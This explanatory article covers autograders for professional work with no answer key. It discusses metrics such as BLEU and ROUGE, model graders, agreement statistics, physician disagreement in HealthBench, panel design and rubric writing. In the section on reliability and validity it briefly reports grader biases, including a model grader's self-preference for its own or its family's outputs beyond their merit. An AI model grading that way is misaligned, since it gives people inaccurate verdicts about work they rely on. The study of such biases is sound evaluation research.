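# Autograders for specialised work: how people and models verify outputs that have no answer key

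## What an autograder is, and how agreement between graders is measured

An autograder is a repeatable procedure for judging a piece of work against stated criteria, whether people or a language model carry it out. In programming courses, the word usually means only software that runs a student's code against a set of tests. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for language models that score one answer at a time. The broader definition suits specialised work, where a panel of doctors or lawyers and a model may apply the same written criteria to the same outputs, and where it matters how closely their verdicts match.

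Language models now draft legal memos, answer patients' questions, summarise hospital charts and extract data from large sets of documents. Someone has to check whether the results are good, often at volumes no team of specialists could read.

### Work without an answer key

A programmer can check a sorting function with a unit test, which runs the function on a known input and compares the result with the right output. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key. Both rely on ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the grader. A due-diligence memo, in which a lawyer tells a buyer what risks come with a company, has no such answer. Two competent lawyers will rank the risks differently, and one may treat as fatal a clause that the other would renegotiate. Many different replies to a patient with chest pain would also be good. Each has to ask about whatever the patient left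 out as well as be accurate, because a reply can be dangerous without saying anything false.

A doctor has usually written a chart summary already, but it makes a poor answer key for a model's version. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split doctors' discharge summaries from 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 separate facts. They looked for each fact in the earlier notes from the same stay, which were all that the summarising models had to work from, and found only 18.8% of them. The rest may reflect decisions on the day of discharge, talks with the patient, follow-up plans or the doctor's own synthesis. A model that reproduced every supported fact would therefore still miss about four-fifths of the key. The true share of supported facts may be higher, because a language model did the matching and, where it read the notes in chunks,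 a single chunk had to support the whole fact. It could therefore miss a conclusion that a doctor pieced together from several notes. Even if the true share were double, most of the facts would still be missing from the notes.

For years researchers avoided the problem by counting shared words. BLEU, designed for machine translation, and ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, both compare an output with a reference text that a person wrote. Both had effectively become standards by 2010, according to *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026), a short history of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text. *WILSON* (2026), a study of models that write pathology diagnoses, defines versions of both scores. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also occur in the reference, lowered if the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L is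 based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the output and the share of the reference that this sequence covers.

Neither calculation accounts for meaning. In an invented example, the reference X-ray report reads "There is no evidence of pneumonia". The output "There is evidence of pneumonia" contradicts it but has a ROUGE-L of 0.91, because all five of its words appear in the reference in the same order. The output "The lungs are clear" agrees with the reference but gets zero because it shares no words with it.

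The real data show the same pattern less starkly. For both models that Dua and colleagues tested, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 tracked overlap on facts *without* support in the notes more closely than overlap on supported facts, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better summary of the chart. Newer measures such as BERTScore compare meanings instead of exact words, which helps with paraphrase, but they still need a reference. Reiter objects more fundamentally that if the output may be better than what the person wrote, differing from the person's text is no longer a fault. Word-overlap scores are still used, which Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, attribute partly to older datasets that come with one reference per item, against which a score is quick to compute.

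### Two jobs

The first job for an autograder is judging a finished piece of professional work, like the memo or the reply to the patient. The second is checking data that a model has extracted from messy documents. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the second. The study used a language model to read 328,605 Italian tax-court judgments, whose layout varies so much that even the names and order of the sections differ. For each legal question that a court decided, the model filled in a record with named fields for the question, the outcome, the winning side, the relevant facts, the laws and cases cited, and other details. The run cost about $1,150. Two tax-law experts then checked 50 of the judgments by hand.

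Much of the difficulty in grading a memo is deciding what "good" means. Most fields in a record do have a right answer somewhere in the source document, but nobody has written those answers down for all 328,605 cases. Software can still check some fields against the source. If a record cites Article 2135 of the Civil Code, for example, software can search the judgment for that article. A link from an extracted value or a claim to the passage that supports it is called provenance, and both memos and records can have it. The distinction between the two jobs isn't sharp, though, because how many separate questions a judgment decides is a matter of opinion. The two experts, working from guidelines they had written together, counted 47 and 37 in the same 20 judgments.

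### Graders, rubrics and verdicts

An expert grader is a practitioner of the field who grades outputs, such as a corporate lawyer who reads the memo. A model grader is a language model that does the same job. Its prompt contains the memo, the criteria and sometimes the underlying contracts, and it returns a verdict. Many papers call it an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model) or a "verifier". Dev and colleagues describe expert graders as the gold standard. The main argument for model graders is that expert grading is slow and expensive.

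A criterion is one statement about an output that a grader marks as met or not met, and a rubric is the list of criteria for a task, usually with points attached. Suppose a company's main supply contract has a clause that lets the supplier cancel if the company changes hands. A rubric for the due-diligence memo might give five points for identifying the clause, two for stating the notice period correctly and three for advising the buyer to get the supplier's consent before closing. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to educational measurement and sort them by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric yields one overall verdict, an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric, like the one for the memo, yields a series of yes-or-no answers.

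Pointwise scoring means grading one output on its own. For example, a memo that identifies the clause and advises getting consent, but gets the notice period wrong, earns eight points out of ten. Pairwise comparison means judging which of two outputs is better. For example, a lawyer reads two memos on the same company and picks the second, perhaps without scoring either.

Model grading got its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, in June 2023 from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the approach. Others had already tried it, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had used it themselves in a blog post. They wanted to know which chatbot answers people would prefer on open-ended questions. A rule-based program could hardly assess such answers, and BLEU and ROUGE were no use, so they asked strong language models, including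 GPT-4. By 2025, 46% of the language-generation papers in a survey by Yang and colleagues used a model grader, up from under 1% before 2023, while 43% used human evaluation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, counted 7 studies in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

### Measuring agreement

The method became respectable because GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. Agreement rates like this are easy to misread. In the following invented example, two graders mark the same 100 criteria.

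| | Grader B: met | Grader B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: met** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Grader A: not met** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of criteria on which the two give the same verdict: (80 + 5) / 100, or 85%.

Cohen's kappa is agreement after removing what chance alone would produce. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the standard formula:

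κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader assigned "met" at random at their usual rate. Grader A says "met" 88% of the time and grader B 87%, so by chance they would both say "met" on 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656 of the criteria and both say "not met" on 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156. Adding these gives p_e = 0.7812. The observed agreement is 0.0688 above chance, out of a possible 0.2188, so kappa is 0.0688 / 0.2188, or about 0.31.

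Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict, so that the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of criteria on which both graders gave it, divided by that same number plus all the disagreements. For "met" this is 160 / 175 = 0.91. For "not met" it is 10 / 25 = 0.40. The average is about 0.66. (F1 normally treats one grader as the reference, but it makes no difference which, since swapping them only makes the 8 and the 7 change places.)

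The three numbers differ because "met" is so common here. Raw agreement weights every criterion equally, so most of it comes from the 80 shared "met" verdicts. Kappa and macro F1 are lower because the graders agreed on only 5 of the 20 criteria that at least one of them marked as failed. If grader B is an expert whose verdicts are treated as correct, then grader A passed 8 of the 13 criteria that the work failed. A verdict of "met" for a criterion that the output does not meet is false credit, and it may matter more than any of the three numbers to someone about to rely on the work.

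If a grader who says "met" every time without reading replaces grader A, raw agreement with B rises to 87%, but kappa falls to zero and macro F1 falls to 0.47. Kappa and macro F1 are therefore on different scales. A grader with no discernment can still get a macro F1 of 0.47, so the earlier macro F1 of 0.66 is not twice as good as the kappa of 0.31.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, had two generations of one model family grade the severity of the same 171 items. They agreed on 66%, but kappa was only 0.177, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. With a written severity rubric, two graders from different families reached a kappa of 0.662. The rubric may not account for all of this large gain, because the pair of models also changed.

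Kappa can also mislead when nearly every verdict is the same. The two experts in the tax-court study rated the form of 28 summaries from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores to 22 and were never more than a point apart, yet kappa came out at −0.11, nominally worse than chance. The averages that Piccioli and colleagues report imply that one expert gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two different ones, and every remaining score was a 5. With so many 5s, the expected agreement by chance is 80.6%, slightly above the observed 78.6%. Piccioli and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC2, a coefficient designed for lopsided ratings, which gives 0.98 on the same data. AC2 better reflects how close the scores were, but it doesn't show whether the experts would agree about a badly written summary, because the sample did not contain one.

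Researchers have not settled on one measure of agreement. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses macro F1 as its main measure because "met" was the rarer verdict in its data, and also reports accuracy and kappa. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, also relies on macro F1 because plain accuracy misleads when one verdict dominates. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users with psychosis, uses kappa rather than F1 because of the same imbalance.

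Both choices are defensible, but both numbers depend on the mix of verdicts. If the invented table kept its 15 disagreements but its 85 agreements were split evenly, 43 "met" and 42 "not met", kappa would rise from 0.31 to 0.70 and macro F1 from 0.66 to 0.85. A kappa from one set of documents is therefore a poor guide to agreement on another set with a different mix. It is safest to publish the four counts, from which a reader can calculate all three measures and the false credit.

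### Reliability and validity

Everything in the previous section compares verdicts with other verdicts. Such comparisons are evidence of reliability, which means that the same grader on a second pass, or another grader with the same criteria, gives the same result. Reliability is different from validity, which means that the procedure measures what it is intended to measure. A grader who always gave the longer memo the higher mark would be perfectly reliable, but the marks would not be valid and so would be useless to the buyer.

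Norman and colleagues tested model graders on pairwise comparisons and found one that was consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 for giving the same verdict on repeated runs, the highest figure in the study. They also showed it each pair of answers in both orders. A grader indifferent to order would pick each position half the time, but Qwen favoured one position by 19 percentage points. Repeating the run would not have exposed this bias, because the bias repeats too. Repeated runs also fail to expose self-preference, a model grader's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of its model family, beyond their merit.

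Reliability is at least easy to check, and worth checking even where it seems guaranteed. Piccioli and colleagues ran their extraction twice on the 50 test judgments with identical settings, including a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. The two runs divided only 30 of the 50 judgments into the same legal questions.

Checking whether a grader's verdicts are valid requires evidence from outside the grader. For a citation, that evidence can be the source document. For a memo or a reply to a patient, it is usually the verdict of experts, but many researchers skip this comparison. Yang and colleagues found 679 papers that used a model grader, of which 254 compared it with human judgments. The comparison also depends on how reliable the experts are. If two cardiologists would mark the same reply differently, a model's agreement with one of them is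 weak evidence that its grade is valid.

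## Using expert graders and finding out how far they agree

How much experts' verdicts are worth depends on who gives them, under what conditions, and how often another expert would have said the opposite.

### Setting up a panel

A degree in the field doesn't make someone a good grader. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation Forum AI picks experts to set and apply standards for AI answers, starting with answers about the news. Forum AI favours people whose work exposes their conclusions to challenge. Candidates first grade practice cases, some with known scores and some ambiguous, so the organisers can see how carefully they reason. The panels mix professional backgrounds so that no one school of thought sets the standard unnoticed.

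Such recruiting is slow, and graders can be hired more cheaply. For *CQA-Eval*, a study of answers to patients' questions, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through the freelance site Upwork at $25 an hour and tried them out in two pilot rounds. The researchers checked credentials as best they could but could not rule out that some were out of date or false. Financial interests also matter, so in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, physicians with a direct conflict of interest took no part in the final decision on the criterion concerned.

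Written instructions stop graders from each using their own definition of "correct". Bologna and colleagues wrote a codebook with definitions and worked examples, which the physicians could consult at any time. Such a codebook takes time to write and revise. At Forum AI, senior experts explain their judgments of real outputs in interviews, staff turn the transcripts into standards, and a largely different group applies them. This helps test whether the standards are clear as written, because someone who helped write a standard already knows what it was supposed to mean.

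A practice round catches misreadings before they affect the data. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute session to go through the scales, rate practice examples and discuss where they differed. The session took four and a half hours of psychiatrists' time in total, before they produced any usable grades. More practice isn't always better, because graders who talk until they agree may be conforming to the group.

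Hiding the source of each output keeps a grader's feelings about AI, or about a particular company, out of the grade. This is easy to do, but graders may still guess the source from clues such as length. In Bologna and colleagues' study, the two models' answers averaged 124 and 170 tokens (word fragments), while the physicians' averaged 106.

At least two people should then grade each item without seeing each other's verdicts, because you can't detect disagreement from a single grade. This is the expensive step. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians took an average of 239 seconds to grade a whole answer on three qualities. Grades from three physicians therefore cost about $5 per answer at $25 an hour, and would cost about $40 at $200 an hour.

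When two graders disagree on an item, a third expert decides the grade. If they disagree on a fifth of the items, 100 items need 200 grades and 20 adjudications, so adjudication adds little to the cost. The third expert's judgment may be no better than the first two, so the original grades are worth keeping. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI model evaluations, asks developers to disclose at least the graders' qualifications and affiliations. Full compliance also requires disclosing the number of graders, how the developer recruited them and any training they received.

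### How often physicians disagree

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations with physician-written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case applies one of 34 criteria to one reply in one conversation. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict.

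Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two graders giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree on 35.4%. Together, these rates imply a kappa of about 0.36, which is low for a benchmark that treats physicians as the standard.

To find where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted this model:

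verdict = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

Differences in how lenient physicians are in general (the physician effect) account for 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how easy the criteria are to meet (the criterion effect) account for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is the case-level residual.

The 81.8% residual includes real differences in quality as well as unexplained disagreement, because the model has no term for the case itself. If one reply tells the patient to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians can agree perfectly about both and still add to the residual.

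The split rate can be used to roughly separate disagreement between physicians from real differences between cases. With two yes-or-no verdicts per case, the average variance within a case is half the split rate, or 0.1125, which is 62% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 60% from physicians judging the same case differently. The other 22 points or so of the residual come from real differences between cases.

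Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for factors that predict disagreement between physicians, and found little. The criterion being applied explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the statistical model. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. When conversations were grouped by medical specialty, none of the 300 possible pairs of specialties differed significantly in disagreement. Whether physicians agree more within their own specialty remains open, because the data did not include their specialties and the researchers had to infer them from the cases each physician graded.

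### The cap on a grader's score

When two physicians disagree, any verdict a grader gives will match one of them and contradict the other. Because they disagree on 22.5% of cases, even a grader that got every unanimous case right could match only 88.75% of the individual verdicts (100% minus half of 22.5%).

Macro F1 has a cap too. The pass rate and the split rate imply that both physicians said "met" in about 65.75% of cases and both said "not met" in 11.75%. One physician scored against the other would get a macro F1 of about 0.68. A perfect grader would get about 0.86 if it matched every unanimous verdict and called every split "not met", which raises F1 for the rarer verdict.

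GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, has a macro F1 of 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas think this probably reflects the cap and not a weakness of the model. The arithmetic supports them only in part. The model does about as well as another physician would, but there seems to be a good deal of room above it. (The comparison is rough, since it pools all the cases and treats each as having two graders.)

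A grader can agree with the average of experts' ratings more closely than the experts agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, reports a kappa of 0.40 between two experts on one quality, "Endorse", while two model graders scored between 0.63 and 0.72 against the experts' average on all three qualities tested. Averaging cancels some of each expert's quirks, which makes the average easier to match, so these scores don't show that the models judge better than the experts.

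### How much of the disagreement could go away

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that much of the ceiling is structural and that better rubrics alone won't raise it. Their data give some reason to doubt this. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately tagged the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, which is not detectably different from the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

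The tags explain only about 3.4% of the variance, so the study treats the effect as modest. The effect looks larger when measured by the number of disagreements. If graders had disagreed on the cases with missing information at the 13.2% rate, the overall rate in this group would have fallen from 19.2% to 13.3%, removing nearly a third of the disagreements. That estimate is probably optimistic, because these cases may differ in other ways. Adding the missing information may also defeat the purpose, since a good reply to a patient who leaves something out is often to ask about it.

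The claim about rubrics is weaker because it rests on comparing 34 existing criteria with one another. If all of them are similarly vague, the comparison won't show that. Nobody rewrote a criterion and had physicians grade again.

When Bologna and colleagues had physicians grade single sentences instead of whole answers, kappa for correctness rose from 0.74 to 0.90, while kappa for relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32. They used Randolph's kappa, which tends to be higher than Cohen's when one verdict dominates. In the evidence-traceable benchmark, where physicians wrote narrow criteria for each item, individual physicians averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 against a reference drawn from two colleagues. The gap from HealthBench's 0.36 is not all due to the criteria, because the tasks differ and a fourth physician had settled the two colleagues' disagreements. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile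 with a fixed limit on how far physicians can agree.

The data also can't separate differences of opinion from slips, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest such inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the residual. If so, adding graders would average out much of that share. "Irreducible" is too strong a word, because the physician-grading study found only that swapping graders or choosing among the existing criteria would not help much.

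### Error, vague criteria and differences of opinion

Graders may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the criterion is vague, or because they hold different professional views. Each cause needs a different remedy, and applying the wrong one can make the data worse.

Mistakes show up when the same person grades the same item again. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians regraded six question-and-answer pairs at the end. Grading whole answers, they matched their earlier verdicts 97% of the time on correctness and 86% on relevance, but only 47% on whether the answer communicated risks. Six pairs is a tiny sample, but the low figure makes sense because a grader has to think of warnings that are missing from the answer. Taking a majority vote among several graders reduces such mistakes. If three graders each err independently on 10% of items, the majority is wrong on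 2.8%.

When a criterion is vague, graders split repeatedly on the same point, and their written reasons show that they read the criterion differently. Voting doesn't fix this, because the next panel will split in the same way. At Forum AI, a senior expert settles the individual item, and staff revise the standard if the splits persist. Two experts using the finished standards reached a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.83 and 0.69 on the quality of news sources and 0.72 on neutrality.

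Precise wording doesn't remove all disagreement among graders. In the evidence-traceable benchmark, physicians' average macro F1 was 0.96 when judging whether a model had calculated a clinical index correctly, but 0.80 when judging whether it had applied evidence properly to the patient.

The best-documented disagreement is among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, who rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages on eight qualities, using 5-point scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Values under 0.40 count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicidal thoughts than on those about ADHD. Low values can arise when the replies are all of similar quality, but one psychiatrist also scored "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" more strictly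 than a colleague, giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that the colleague rated 4.

The reason for the disagreement came out in interviews. The strict psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague thought it was enough that the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that an adjudicator can't resolve the disagreement, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical position.

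They are right about the adjudicator, but better criteria could still help. Both psychiatrists would almost certainly give the same verdict on the criterion "The reply states that it comes from an AI". They would then disagree about how many points it deserves, but that disagreement would be visible, and whoever is responsible for the chatbot could settle it once instead of leaving it hidden in 360 scores.

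### What a majority vote erases

Suppose two of three psychiatrists accept a referral as an adequate boundary, and the third requires the reply to state explicitly that it comes from an AI. They grade 100 replies that all refer the user to a professional and never mention being an AI. The majority vote marks all 100 as met, so the final labels are the same as if the panel had been unanimous. A developer building a tool for isolated users would want to know that one of the three psychiatrists had failed every reply. A model grader that applied the stricter standard would be marked wrong on all 100. If the organisers had happened to recruit two strict psychiatrists, every label would be reversed.

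Averaging has a similar problem. A 4 and a 2 make a 3, which neither psychiatrist would give.

Goldfarb and colleagues accept that some disputes are what they call "reasonable pluralism". They send these to a larger group and take a majority vote if that group can't agree either. A larger group makes the result depend less on who was on the panel, but a majority vote still leaves the minority view out of the label.

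Jafari and colleagues would keep the disagreement between experts. They recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, storing ratings by approach, and sending the items experts disagree on most for human review. For a tool with one known use, such as a crisis line, they suggest giving more weight to experts whose approach suits that use.

Keeping the spread of graders' votes makes results harder to summarise, and a leaderboard needs a single number. The simplest compromise is to publish the majority vote with its count, so that readers can tell a 2–1 result from a 3–0. HealthBench's data would need more graders for this, because a 1–1 split has no majority.

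### Errors particular to human graders

A halo effect occurs when a grader's overall impression affects the scores for separate qualities. In Jafari and colleagues' data, scores for the severity of potential harm and its likelihood had a correlation of 0.914, although some of that may reflect a real link between the two. The scores for empathy and boundaries are better evidence. Their correlation was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.40 for another, and the difference must come from the raters because both rated the same replies.

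Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the halo effect from real differences in essay quality by measuring the correlation between a rater's scores for different qualities that remains after a statistical model accounts for essay quality and rater strictness. For trained essay raters, it was 0.36 and 0.47 on one set of essays and 0.53 and 0.59 on another. When the statistical model used only the human scores, the estimates for the same raters were between 0 and 0.26, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Scoring each quality separately roughly halved the halo effect in model graders. It may well help human raters too, but Sunkavalli did not test that.

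Length and style can also affect a grade. Bologna and colleagues' graders gave physician-written answers 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when they read the whole answer, but 0.99 when they judged sentence by sentence. Scores for the models' longer answers changed much less. GPT-4's rose from 0.92 to 0.98, and those of Llama 3.1, an open model, stayed at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders mistook brevity for inaccuracy. The graders may instead have marked short answers down for leaving things out, which they couldn't see when judging one sentence at a time.

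The evidence on fatigue comes from simpler work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people labelling the sentiment of texts. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The rise was steady for two of the three, and their long runs became most common in the batches where kappa fell fastest. The order of items may also matter. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they gave lower subjectivity scores after several very subjective texts in a row. Shuffling the items separately for each grader keeps such effects from concentrating on the same items.

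Some grading is very fast. The human graders in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) took 5 to 10 minutes to review a conversation with ten responses, on seven attributes. If they scored every response on every attribute, that is 4 to 9 seconds per score, including the reading. Even at that pace, 1,000 conversations took 80 to 170 hours. This doesn't show that the scores were poor, but it would help to know how often the graders would give the same response the same score a second time.

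Testing a model grader against experts who have already read its verdicts risks inflating its score. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled themes in conversations about community life. Those who saw a model's suggestions were no faster, but they adopted many of them. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

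Experts may be less prone than crowdworkers to over-rely on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker over-reliance, or none, in studies where specialists did tasks from their own jobs. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with a model's scores and reasons. The raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a 5-point scale.

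Dong and colleagues also planted 26 wrong scores among the model's. Someone using the raters' agreement ratings to tell a planted score from a sound one would be right about 77% of the time. That is well above chance, but the planted scores were off by at least two points and anyone could check them against the video. The drop in error is also less impressive than it looks, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the model's comments too.

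It is safer to show the model's verdict only after the expert has recorded one, so that the expert's verdict stays independent and can still be used to measure agreement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes in several languages, did this and then had an expert review a set of items chosen for disagreement. Comparing the verdicts turned up several correct labels that the human annotators had missed.

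## Writing criteria for work that has no single right answer

A rubric's requirements can affect pass rates far more than the choice of model grader. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had models from one family grade reports on the security of made-up cloud systems. When only the rubric changed, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% to 100%. Swapping the model grader usually changed that share by a few percentage points.

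### From experts' remarks to criteria

Starting from real outputs, good and bad, helps because a task description doesn't show how the work goes wrong. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool for writing and testing criteria. Two graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this useful. One of them noticed rules that the task instructions had left out. A participant who had skipped this step thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

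Annotators for *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) wrote criteria from the instructions alone, so that nobody could tailor a criterion to a particular response. That makes sense when the rubric will be used to choose between two known answers. For professional work, where failures are hard to foresee, seeing outputs first is probably worth the risk of tailoring, provided the writers then test the rubric on outputs they haven't seen.

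Experts next say what separates the good outputs from the bad, preferably in comments on particular passages. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes how a model can do this conversion by drafting a rubric from experts' inline comments and then refining it. Refinement made the rubric cover more of a reference rubric's criteria in five of six domains, but it also added a few more inappropriate criteria. Overall agreement with the reference improved in four domains.

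Each remark then becomes one statement that a grader can check. Suppose a lawyer reads an AI-written review of a software contract and comments, "Too soft on liability. If they lose all our data, they owe us one month's fees." The criterion might be "States that the supplier's liability for lost data is capped at one month's fees". *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says every criterion should be atomic (it checks one thing), self-contained (it includes the facts the grader needs) and non-overlapping (no two criteria reward the same feature).

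Good lawyers may disagree on some of the points a review raises, such as whether to sign with that cap in place. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work with patient records, uses the rule that a criterion should check the reasoning when the conclusion is debatable. Here, the criterion "Compares the cap with the likely cost of losing the data" gives credit to a careful review whether or not it recommends signing.

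### Three bad criteria, rewritten

These invented criteria are for the same contract review.

| Fault | Bad criterion | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | "Explains the liability cap and the renewal clause and suggests changes" | "States that the supplier's liability for lost data is capped at one month's fees"; "States that the contract renews for a year unless the customer gives 90 days' notice"; "Proposes replacement wording for the liability cap" |
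| Vague | "Deals thoroughly with data protection" | "States that the contract sets no deadline for the supplier to report a data breach" |
| Rewards mere mention | "Mentions price increases" | "States that the supplier may raise prices by up to 10% a year without the customer's consent" |

If a single criterion requires a review to explain two clauses and suggest changes, graders will disagree on whether to pass a review that explains both clauses but suggests no changes. Such a criterion can be split using the test in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), under which each new part must be able to fail while all the others pass. The original points must also be divided among the parts, because splitting a five-point criterion into three parts worth five points each would triple its weight.

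The word "thoroughly" leaves each grader to decide what a thorough answer contains. The rewrite makes the expert decide once, in advance. But a review then gets no credit for spotting a data problem the expert didn't think of, and loses nothing for missing it. Asgari and colleagues measured this by adding to each system a real weakness the rubric's author had not known about. The hand-written criteria caught none of the 12 reports that omitted it. A rubric with one open-ended criterion, which required the report to mention every other real weakness, caught all 12. That criterion worked because the grader had a complete list of each system's weaknesses. A contract comes with no such list, so an open-ended criterion for a legal review would depend much more on the grader's own expertise.

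The criterion "Mentions price increases" would pass a review that wrongly says prices can only rise with inflation. A criterion that states the correct terms would catch the error. The physician-assistant benchmark takes the same approach to lab results. The criterion should say that the answer correctly gives creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) as 0.9 mg/dL, not that it "mentions the creatinine value".

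### Points, penalties and a second expert

Here is a short rubric for the contract review.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the supplier's liability for lost data is capped at one month's fees | +8 |
| States that the contract renews for a year unless the customer gives 90 days' notice | +5 |
| Proposes replacement wording for the liability cap | +3 |
| Tells the customer that it can cancel at any time, which the contract does not allow | −6 |

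Without the penalty, a review that gave the false advice about cancelling would score as well as one that didn't. With the penalty, a review that gives the false advice but meets the other three criteria still gets 10 of the 16 points. If the firm would never send such a review to a client, the rubric needs a separate rule that the false advice fails the review outright, because no sensible points deduction would be enough.

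Some benchmarks weight all criteria equally. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) attaches exactly 30 criteria to each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. In a pilot, shorter lists missed core content and longer ones included minor details, and most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights ignore how serious an error is. By comparison, *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, uses 15 to 40 weighted criteria per task, and *LiveMedBench* averages six.

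A second expert should read the rubric before anyone uses it. For ClinConsensus, a physician other than the author reviewed every case, and senior clinicians then audited a random fifth. For RubricBench, two annotators wrote criteria separately, and a senior reviewer merged the lists and kept only what had consensus. Keeping only the consensus removes personal preferences, but it may also remove a requirement that only one annotator knew about, so it is worth asking that annotator why they included it.

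### Trying the rubric on fresh outputs

Testing a rubric requires outputs that its writers haven't seen, each with an expert's overall verdict of acceptable or not. The useful results are the share of acceptable outputs that pass and the share of unacceptable outputs that fail, because a single accuracy figure can make a useless rubric look good. One of Asgari and colleagues' model-written rubrics failed 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. On a test set that was 90% flawed, it would be 89% accurate.

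Rubrics that require every criterion to be met are especially prone to failing good outputs. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, and their errors are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of good outputs pass, even though none of the criteria looks faulty on its own.

To find which criteria are responsible for right and wrong rejections, Asgari and colleagues divide one point equally among the criteria that each rejected output failed. The share is credit if the output was bad and blame if it was good, so a bad report that fails three criteria gives each a third of a point of credit. This equal split is the exact Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. The Shapley value averages what each criterion adds over every order in which the criteria could be added to the rubric. The split is equal because only the first failed criterion in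 an order changes the verdict, and each failed criterion is equally likely to come first.

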